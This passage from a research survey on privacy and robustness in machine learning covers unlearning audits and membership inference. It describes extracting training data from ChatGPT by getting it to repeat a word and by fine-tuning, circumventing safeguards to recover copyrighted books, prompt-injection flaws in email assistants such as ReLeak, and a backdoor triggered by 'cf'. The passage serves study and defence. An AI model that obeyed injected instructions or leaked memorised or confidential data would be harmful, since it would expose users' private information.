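| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 21.9% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
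| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Leakage rose for every method except anti-adversarial training, where it didn't change. The increases ranged from a factor of 1.16 (BiDO) to 6.59 (NegLS). The middle column reports the best of three attacks, including the standard one, so it can't be lower than the first column, but most of the increases are far too large for this to explain.

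NegLS works by making the classifier overconfident, which disrupts the standard search. Its designers had tried larger steps and cross-entropy separately, but not together. Designers of defences against adversarial examples similarly tested adaptive attacks but missed the one that worked. On CelebA, another set of celebrity photographs, leakage from NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, so the weakness depends on the data.

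On FaceScrub, all the defended networks still leaked less than the ordinary network under the strongest attack. On CelebA, however, the network defended with MID leaked more than the ordinary one (78.1% compared with 69.5%). Anti-adversarial training remained effective, but only against these particular changes to the attack, and it deliberately makes a network easy to fool.

### Does robustness predict leakage more widely?

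Torp and colleagues found that robustness predicts how much a network leaks to model inversion, but they exempted defences such as NegLS and Trap-MID, which disrupt the attack's gradients. Smith and colleagues suspected that these defences looked like exceptions only because the standard attack had failed against them. They tested the relationship on 32 networks trained with eight other methods, including the exempted ones.

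The formula that Torp and colleagues published had a pseudo-$R^2$ (roughly, the share of the variation in leakage that the formula accounts for) of only 0.317. Refitting the formula to 16 other networks raised this to 0.598. Adding the adapted attacks to the refitted formula gave 0.655, adding the robust evaluator instead gave 0.701, and adding both gave 0.740. Refitting alone produced about two thirds of the total increase.

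The robust evaluator gave much higher scores than the ordinary evaluator to faces from adversarially trained networks, and lower scores to faces from most other networks. It may be detecting facial structure that the ordinary evaluator misses, or it may be biased towards networks trained the same way it was. Such a bias would create a correlation between robustness and measured leakage.

The ordinary evaluator gave the opposite result. Under the strongest attacks, it identified 63.2% of the faces reconstructed from the network with stronger adversarial training and 96.9% of those from the ordinary network, although the ordinary network is much easier to fool. By a third measure, which uses another face-recognition network to compare the reconstructions with the real photographs, the ordinary network's faces were also closer to the originals. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as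 ground truth. Asking people to identify the faces, as Fredrikson and colleagues did in 2015, would be a better test.

The cause of the relationship is also uncertain. One proposed explanation is that a robust network's gradients point towards realistic changes to a face, which an image generator can follow. But a direct measure of this alignment had a pseudo-$R^2$ of only 0.085 on the 32 networks. The randomized experiment by Torp and colleagues remains the best causal evidence, but it tested only one way of making a network less robust. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence could prevent inversion without losing robustness.

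### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Suppose Alice leaves the company and asks it to delete her photographs after the face classifier has trained on them. The company could retrain the classifier without them, or use an unlearning method to try to get the same result with less computation. One exact method splits the data into parts and trains a model on each, as PATE and DPA do, so the company only has to retrain the models whose parts contained Alice's photographs. Most methods make small adjustments to the finished model, with no proof that the result matches retraining. SCRUB, for example, pushes the model's predictions on the deleted records away from its earlier ones while keeping its other predictions the same.

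Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA to test unlearning methods. The attacker has to tell whether a model was trained on an image and then unlearned it, or was never trained on it. To do this, the attacker trains one group of shadow models on the image and then applies the unlearning method to them, and trains another group without the image. Earlier tests had mostly used a single rule for all images.

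They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images. Before unlearning, the old and new attacks were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the SCRUB or SPARSITY method, the old attack was right less than 55% of the time, close to guessing. The new attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the old attack was right 54% of the time, the new one would be right 58% to 62%. These methods therefore removed much of the leakage, but less than the old test suggested.

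Every method also made some of the deleted images easier to identify than before. One reason is that unlearning can go too far. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on text that included 100 random strings, then tried to make it unlearn them. The attack was least successful after two rounds of unlearning. By the tenth, it worked as well as it had before unlearning, because the model assigned the strings a much lower probability than a model never trained on them would.

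The researchers then changed the unlearning method to resist their own attack. The new version stopped unlearning a string once the string's probability had fallen to the level given by a model that had never seen it. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, probably because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of those it had already finished.

Unlearning can also weaken privacy for people who didn't ask for their data to be removed. After unlearning with either SCRUB or SPARSITY, more than half of the images that stayed in the training set became easier to identify. Many unlearning methods train further on the remaining data, which encourages memorization. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also reports that existing membership attacks work slightly better on the remaining records after unlearning.

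The attacker in these tests knows the training and unlearning algorithms and has similar data, which is more than many real attackers would have. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether deletion worked from attacks under more realistic conditions, such as black-box access. If an attack succeeds in the first kind of test, deletion was incomplete, even if few outsiders could exploit that.

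Tests that use less compute may be enough for ranking methods, since Hayes and colleagues found that the methods ranked similarly under their new attack and the old one. But *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing the attack could change the ranking.

### Poison and altered images as probes

Data poisoning offers another way to test unlearning. The tester plants poisoned records, trains the model, applies the unlearning method to delete them, and checks whether the poison still works. The advantage is that the tester knows exactly which effect should disappear. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), Pawelczyk and colleagues found that unlearning could not fully remove the effects of poisoning.

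*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on mislabelled images and on backdoors, assuming that the model's owner had already found all the poison. How well unlearning worked varied greatly with the type of poisoning and the settings. One method maintained the model's accuracy when forgetting 2,500 mislabelled images, but not 5,000. Poison is designed to have a strong effect, so failing to remove it doesn't necessarily mean that an ordinary photograph would leave a trace.

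*The Unseen Threat* used clean data and borrowed another technique from robustness research, making small adversarial changes to the forgotten images before testing models on them. Unlearned models recognized the altered images more often than retrained models did, so a test that used only the original images could miss some of what the unlearned models retained.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership inference to calculate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which here measures how far an unlearning method falls short of its goal. Methods with proven guarantees had very small lower bounds, while those without often had bounds in the tens or higher. The audit covers only $\delta = 0$. An $\varepsilon$ of 20 would mean that some outcome is up to 485 million times as likely under one model as under the other. Counting right and wrong guesses could not establish a ratio that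 large, so the largest values probably depend on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. The small bounds are consistent with the proofs but, as in any audit, can't confirm them.

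## Evidence from deployed language models

Companies usually train chatbots in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and it memorizes some passages along the way. Safety training then teaches it to answer like an assistant and refuse certain requests, but the memorized passages can remain in the weights. Anyone who finds an input that gets past the safety training may also get those passages, so privacy depends on robustness.

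Researchers have tested these shared techniques on commercial products. These products have safeguards that most laboratory models lack, such as output filters, and they also have real users whose data could leak. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, and a provider can change or withdraw a product at any time, so the results are harder to check and repeat than those of laboratory experiments.

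### Training data from ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. They first prompted it with random snippets of text, which is enough to make many base models output memorized passages. By this test, ChatGPT looked more private than any earlier model, with only 0.02% of its output tokens belonging to memorized passages, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without chat training.

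"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" (2023) reports that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat one word forever, it eventually dropped its chatbot style and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. The rate of memorized text rose about 150-fold, to roughly 3% of tokens. With $200 of queries, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorized personal information such as names, phone numbers and addresses.

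Nobody outside OpenAI could look these passages up in the training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a 9-terabyte collection of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. This threshold is cautious, since news articles written after the collection never overlapped with it by more than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. However, the method misses many matches. A manual web search found 150 of 494 outputs online, and the collection contained only 70 of those 150. Neither check can confirm a leak of text that was never on the public web, which would be the most serious kind.

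The clearest evidence that ChatGPT had memorized text it did not normally reveal comes from a follow-up test. The researchers prompted it with the openings of the 1,000 longest passages it had produced. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly only 3.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the model without chat training. An ordinary memorization test would therefore have missed almost all of this memorized text. Part of the gap may come from the chat format, since a chatbot tends to reply to a text instead of continuing it. Adversarial compression and confusion-inducing prompts exposed similar hidden memorization in open models.

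### What changed afterwards

The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. According to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*, OpenAI then began flagging such requests as a violation of its terms of service. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, reports that OpenAI has patched this attack but that the general problem remains.

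The repeated-word attack didn't work well on other models. It failed on GPT-4, and $113 of queries to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced text from only 23 training documents.

Fine-tuning was a more general way around the safeguards. OpenAI sells a service that lets customers train its models further on their own data, and this extra training can undo the chat training. After fine-tuning, the share of outputs containing memorized text rose from 0.3% to 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 1.0% to 20.5% for GPT-4, not counting text from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 required special research access. Nasr and colleagues expect this weakness to be harder to patch without major changes to the service.

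Fine-tuning also made it possible to target particular documents. Given the beginning of an excerpt from a published book, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced at least the next 50 tokens exactly in 4% of cases. The true rate for training documents may be higher, because some excerpts may not have been in the training data.

### Books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover much longer texts. In August and September 2025, they tested four models on 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States. In the main experiments, the only text they supplied from each book was a short passage from its beginning.

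A model that reproduces a long text usually changes a few words, so exact matching would be too strict. But counting every short match would include common phrases. Their measure, *near-verbatim recall*, works as follows:

1. Find the runs of words that are identical in the book and the model's output and come in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by at most two words, then discard any shorter than 20 words.
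3. Join the remaining runs if at most ten words separate them and they line up in both texts, then discard any shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the length of the book.

Suppose a model reproduces 60 words of a 10,000-word story, gets the next five wrong, and then reproduces another 50. The measure counts 110 words, or 1.1% of the story. It would not count a separate passage of 80 correct words, so it probably misses some memorized text.

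The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The second column shows whether the researchers had to circumvent the model's safeguards before it would start reproducing the book.

| Model | Circumvention needed to start | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
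| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The "No" for Gemini needs some qualification. Gemini complied with the first request, but the researchers later had to adjust their settings and requests to keep a copyright filter from cutting off the output.

The researchers also recovered at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most combinations of book and model yielded 10% of the text or less. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and no model could continue it past the opening.

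These figures aren't a ranking of how much each model memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, but more of the book came out when the researchers started again at each chapter. Its 4.0% therefore partly measures how well its safeguards worked against one procedure.

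The books are also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues selected most of them because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized them heavily, and copies are common in collections of training text. Language models are much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data. The study is therefore stronger evidence about safeguards and copyright than about personal data, such as a private email that appears only once.

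The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. By then, Claude's user interface no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which shows how quickly such an experiment can become impossible to repeat there.

### Assistants that read email and web pages

An assistant can also leak data that it never memorized. Many companies give assistants access to employees' email and files, and an assistant may read text from strangers while answering a question. Instructions hidden in an email (prompt injection) can make it send confidential information to an attacker, so a robustness failure directly causes a privacy harm.

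*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw through which a malicious email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user. Okemwa's *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (June 2026) reports another flaw, which exposed company files and authentication codes through Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

The most recent case is ReLeak, a set of three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed on December 3, 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an email could trigger the leak even if the victim never opened it. The attacks bypassed Microsoft's defences against prompt injection. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and Cato knows of no affected customers. ReLeak was a demonstration by researchers, although the headline of *Hackers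 build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

Real attackers are attempting prompt injection, however. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Finding such emails doesn't show how often they work. Similarly, reports of flaws show that a real product's protections failed, but they usually give no success rate over many attempts.

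Laboratory tests can measure how often attacks succeed. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave six models a made-up secret and simulated tools that recorded any attempt to send it out. The secret works like a canary in a privacy audit, but it is in the text the model reads instead of in its training data. GPT-4o never complied when a web page openly told it to leak the secret, but when the same request looked like a routine technical step, the most effective wordings succeeded every time.

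The disguised requests seem to work because models have trouble distinguishing instructions from text they are only supposed to read, rather than because the wording persuades them to break a rule. When Rahman and Kim removed the instruction to keep the secret confidential, the success rate of the disguised requests rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, with overlapping margins of error, and the open requests still failed. The 0% success rate for open requests was misleading in the same way as many early results for defences against adversarial examples, because the attack hadn't been adapted to the defence.

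In these tests, restricting where data could be sent provided robust protection, as did separating the model that reads untrusted text from the ability to send anything, but relying on the model to recognize an attack did not. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a version of this separation for email, in which one agent reads messages but can't send any, and passes a structured summary to a second agent that can. The paper reports tests of the design on 649 attacks drawn from a public challenge with more than 460,000 submissions. The separation removes the direct route from a malicious email to the send command, though a summary could still contain false information.

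Attack success rates measured in the laboratory may not carry over to products. A malicious document can do harm only if an assistant retrieves it, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* points out that many earlier tests skipped this step. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses fictional people and simulated environments and tests no production assistants. This design makes the benchmark safe and repeatable, but each attack would need redesigning to work on a real system.

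Protections based on differential privacy, such as DP-Fusion, seem to be rare outside research. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 public tools for keeping users' prompts private from chatbot providers. None used differential privacy; they relied on running a model locally, removing sensitive words or using secure hardware.

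### How realistic is membership inference?

These leaks happened in products, while most evidence for membership inference comes from models that researchers trained themselves. In March 2026, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argued that the threat is weak under realistic conditions. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, including LiRA, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. In their view, an attack is a genuine threat only if it meets five conditions:

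1. Membership would reveal something sensitive that the attacker didn't already know.
2. The target model isn't overfitted, meaning that its accuracy is at most 10 percentage points higher on training data than on new data.
3. The model is good enough to deploy, with accuracy within 5% of the best available.
4. At least 95% of the records that the attack identifies as members really are members, even when only 10% of the candidates are.
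5. The attack is affordable.

No attack met the last four conditions together. The fourth is hard to meet because most people an attacker might ask about are not in the training set. If a share $p$ of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

On shopping records, LiRA had a true positive rate of 4.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members, 97.6% of the records it flags are members. This falls to 82% if 10% of candidates are members, and to 29% if 1% are.

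For the first condition, Jebreel and colleagues describe a paradox. If a training set covers only some of a hospital's patients, a record that seems to be Alice's might belong to someone similar, so she can plausibly deny that it is hers. If the set covers every patient, the attacker already knows she is in it.

This argument works best when the attacker wants to learn some further fact about Alice. It is much weaker when membership is itself the secret. The review also gives an example of this, a model trained only on patients with HIV. Alice's membership in that training set would reveal her diagnosis even if the set didn't include every patient with HIV.

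The review also treats missing evidence as a weakness of the attacks. In 24 of the 61 combinations, the original papers didn't give enough information to check for overfitting, and in 27 of the other 37 the model was overfitted. Researchers have therefore rarely tested these attacks on the kind of model a company would deploy, but this doesn't prove the attacks would fail on one. The review cites a more direct result, in which LiRA's effectiveness collapsed once the researchers reduced overfitting and used realistic shares of members.

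The condition on computation is strict for small models. According to the review, LiRA requires too much computation in most realistic cases because it needs 32 to 256 shadow models. But if each takes half an hour to train, as in one of the label-only experiments, 32 of them take 16 hours on one machine. Precision averaged across records can also hide the risk to unusual ones, such as the mislabelled images that LiRA could identify almost every time.

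Extracting training data from ChatGPT avoids several of the review's objections. The target was a widely used product, and the attack cost $200 and needed no shadow models. An exact copy of a long, distinctive passage is also unlikely to be a coincidence. The attacker didn't need to already have Alice's record, and the output could contain her contact details. However, the attacker couldn't choose whose details the repeated-word attack would produce.

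The two findings are compatible because Jebreel and colleagues cover only models that make predictions. They leave language models and image generators to future work because these are known to memorize and leak training data. Their review is a good reason to doubt that an outsider could reliably identify the training photographs of an office face classifier that isn't overfitted, but it doesn't support the same conclusion for a chatbot trained on private messages. Membership inference also remains useful for privacy audits, which don't depend on a realistic attacker.

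## What surveys, standards and software show about the separation of the two communities

Asi and colleagues called research on privacy and robustness "mostly separate" in 2023, but only as background and without giving figures. The most direct test would be a citation analysis that counts how often papers in each field cite the other. Authorship, conferences, surveys and software provide less direct evidence, some of which suggests that the fields are separate and some that they overlap.

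### People and conferences

Several leading researchers work in both fields. Carlini helped break defences against adversarial examples and develop LiRA, a membership inference attack. Papernot worked on both the substitute attack and PATE.

The fields also share conferences. The 19th AISec workshop, on AI in security and privacy, took place in November 2026. The call for papers for the *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (IEEE SaTML, 2025) mentions "developing a unified, coherent scientific community", which suggests the organisers didn't think one existed yet. The call for the *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026) invited papers on security, privacy and fairness. According to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), the programme chairs were Konrad Rieck, who leads a research group on machine learning and security,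 and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University, who studies differential privacy.

Researchers at a shared conference can hear about each other's work without using it. The programme can include robustness papers and privacy papers but none that tests both.

### Surveys

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, complain that researchers often examine attacks "in isolation". They compare their survey with six earlier ones, each about a single topic: data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks or model extraction. The comparison is weak evidence of separation, because they chose the six to show what was new about their own survey, and broader overviews already existed.

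Wang and Luan's survey sorts attacks by direction. Poisoning goes from data to model, for example, and membership inference goes from model to data. This makes it easy to describe chains of attacks, such as poisoning that increases membership leakage. Although the survey is meant to unify the subject, it gives little attention to ordinary adversarial examples, the best-known robustness problem, because other surveys already cover them.

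Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) started from robustness in a survey covering 20 years, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their search terms included "membership inference" and "model extraction" but not "differential privacy". They screened 412 sources and ended up with 253 references.

Their survey discusses privacy defences but wrongly lists PixelDP among methods for protecting training data, on the grounds that its stable outputs are "thus privacy-preserving". Lecuyer and colleagues had explained that PixelDP's purpose is unrelated to protecting training data. One mistake is weak evidence about a whole field, but it shows how the name "differential privacy" can mislead readers who know the technique only from robustness research.

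### How each field reports a result

Privacy researchers have a widely accepted formal definition of privacy. A paper on private training reports $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and the guarantee covers every attack on the trained model. Guarantees can also be combined. If a company trains two models on the same photographs, each with $\varepsilon = 1$, then releasing both has a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 2.

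Robustness researchers first have to decide what the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows, and how many queries are allowed. They then usually report accuracy under attack. Tekeste and colleagues recommend using strong adaptive attacks and standard test suites, and reporting accuracy both with and without an attack.

Results for different attackers don't add up in the same way. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of images when an attacker changes every pixel slightly, and on 60% when an attacker changes a small patch. If the attacker can choose the better method for each image, accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many images the classifier gets wrong under both attacks. Finding the actual figure requires a combined test.

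In robustness papers, "budget" usually means the amount of change or number of queries an attacker is allowed, while in privacy papers it means the total leakage the defender will accept.

Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, write that it is unclear what $\varepsilon$ means in practice or how to set it. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results on defences against adversarial examples and poisoning are "routinely incomparable", because papers use different assumptions and methods. Some robustness defences, such as randomized smoothing, do come with a proof, and many privacy defences, such as MemGuard, have only been tested against particular attacks.

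### A private model with a backdoor

A model can do well on one field's test and completely fail the other's. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor by inserting the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training sentences and giving those sentences the attacker's chosen label. They then compared ordinary training with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$, a strong privacy guarantee by the field's standards.

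| Poisoned sentences | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, DP-SGD | Accuracy on clean sentences, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 88.1% |

The privacy guarantee is the same in every row. A typical privacy evaluation of the last model would correctly report $\varepsilon = 1$ and an accuracy of 88.1%, but neither number would show that adding one word produces the attacker's label almost every time. A robustness researcher who tested only 67 poisoned sentences could wrongly conclude that DP-SGD stops backdoors.

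Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to group privacy, a guarantee that weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. That fits the direction of the results, but the theorem's bound is too loose to explain the 2.0% success rate with 67 poisoned sentences. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound allows only six poisoned records to make an outcome about 400 times as likely. Clipping and noise must have limited this particular attack much more than the theorem guarantees.

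The same paper tests ONION, a defence that deletes words a language model flags as out of place. ONION removed the trigger from every test sentence and kept backdoor success between 6.8% and 8.3%, however many sentences the attacker had poisoned. It reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. ONION did very well by the usual robustness measures, but the experiment didn't measure whether it changed what the model leaks about its training data.

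### Standards and guides

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues puts adversarial examples, poisoning and privacy attacks into one scheme, with common terms for what attackers know and can do. It is meant to reduce differences in terminology between communities. For example, Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" for the ability to withstand both security and privacy attacks, while Tekeste and colleagues use it only for keeping outputs correct.

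For predictive models such as the face classifier, the taxonomy distinguishes three attacker aims: disrupting a service, causing wrong outputs and extracting information. The diagram shows them as separate circles. The index for these models lists no attack under both wrong outputs and privacy, although the poisoning attack in *Truth Serum* adds false labels to expose other people's records.

The index for generative models is less divided, since it lists prompt injection and backdoor poisoning under both headings. This is consistent with the attacks on email assistants.

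Vassilev and colleagues also recommend evaluating every new defence on several properties at once. Their section on trade-offs covers those between robustness and accuracy, robustness and fairness, robustness and explainability, and privacy and fairness. It doesn't mention a trade-off between privacy and robustness, even though Song, Shokri and Mittal had shown in 2019 that adversarial training can increase membership leakage. The taxonomy contains no experiments on how defences interact.

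Like the NIST taxonomy, Cavallaro and De Cristofaro's guide for the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a British reference work, mostly treats robustness and privacy separately. They cover attacks on a model's behaviour and the defences against them first, then do the same for privacy. They draw some links between the two, noting for instance that someone who copies a spam filter can often evade it. But they cite PixelDP only for the drawbacks of certified models, without mentioning that its proof comes from differential privacy. Their one example of conflicting aims is that differential privacy can reduce accuracy for minorities.

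### Software

Waheed and colleagues reviewed 11 software libraries for testing models. They rated the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox the most comprehensive for security. It focuses on adversarial examples and poisoning but also covers some privacy risks. They concluded that none of the libraries supports testing how a defence affects risks it wasn't designed for.

Amulet's designers built the library to fill this gap, so they had a reason to choose criteria that favour it. A user of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox could presumably still write a short program that trains a robust model and then runs a privacy attack on it, but such combinations are a main purpose of Amulet.

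Amulet covers eight risks:

- **Security:** adversarial examples, poisoning and model theft.
- **Privacy:** membership inference, attribute inference, distribution inference and data reconstruction.
- **Fairness:** discrimination between groups.

Attacks and defences use a common format, so a user can train a model with one defence and test it against an unrelated attack. The designers reused their DP-SGD code unchanged in the film-review experiment.

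They also tested how adversarial training affects two other risks. Its effect on attribute inference was small or inconsistent. On census data, the attack's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points for both race and sex. On face photographs, results for race varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

Model theft showed a clearer pattern. On the same face dataset, agreement between the stolen copy and the original rose from 88% to nearly 100% as adversarial training became stronger. But the original also became less accurate, and the share of matching predictions that were correct fell from 84% to 66%. Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes decision boundaries easier to predict, but they leave open whether better training would remove the effect.

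Amulet has only one or two attacks for most risks, and no defences against attribute or distribution inference. Its standard attacks are useful for finding obvious side effects, but they can't replace adaptive attacks.

Much of this work comes from a small group of collaborators. SSG Research's *Unintended Interactions among ML Risks and Defenses* lists Amulet, the framework by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan for predicting side effects, and the Def\Con rule for combining defences. The paper on the framework won a distinguished paper award at a major security conference in 2024, so other security researchers have noticed the work.

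### Arguments for and against integration

Surveys, conference programmes and libraries can show what researchers look for and measure, but not whether closer contact between the fields would produce better defences. Past borrowing between them has had mixed results. Adaptive attacks exposed weak privacy defences, but MemGuard's use of adversarial examples failed.

In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) argues for integration. He considers five goals: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and measuring uncertainty. He looks for evidence that pursuing each goal harms each of the others, and finds an example in all 20 cases. He mostly limits himself to one standard technique per goal, such as DP-SGD for privacy. He argues that if harmful interactions were rare, such a narrow search wouldn't have found them in every case.

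Cresswell shows that harmful interactions are widespread, but not how often they occur or how large they are. He deliberately leaves out cases where one goal helps another, and a similar search might find many of those too. Some of his examples are also harms that a company may be able to avoid. The loss of robustness under DP-SGD, for instance, depends heavily on the clipping length. Although he wants to bring the fields together, he also confuses their tests when he describes an experiment by Boenisch and colleagues as membership inference. They had measured attacks with adversarial examples.

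Cresswell recommends benchmarks that cover several goals, a searchable registry of known interactions, and conferences that allow longer papers. He advises companies to rank their goals before building a model and to check every goal after each change. He answers the objection that pursuing so many goals at once is unrealistic by saying that companies can set priorities and focus on the most likely and serious conflicts.

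Researchers also have good reasons to specialize. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning posted online between 2021 and July 2024, or about nine a day, which is too many for anyone to follow closely. They acknowledge that joint evaluation takes more resources and can make defences harder to compare. If a new method improves privacy but reduces robustness, there may be no general way to decide whether it is better.

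Separate definitions also make it clear what a defence promises, whereas a combined "trustworthiness" score would hide which promise had failed.

Privacy and robustness also protect different people. In the office example, privacy protects the employees in the training photographs, including those who have since left, while robustness protects the people and property behind the door. Making the classifier harder to fool does not protect a former employee whose photographs it leaks.

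These arguments strongly support keeping the definitions separate, but they give much less support for testing only one property. A privacy researcher can keep using $\varepsilon$ and still check for a backdoor, and a robustness researcher can run a membership inference attack without adopting a new theory. Testing every combination would be a lot of work, but frameworks like the one by Duddu and colleagues could help researchers decide which tests to run first.
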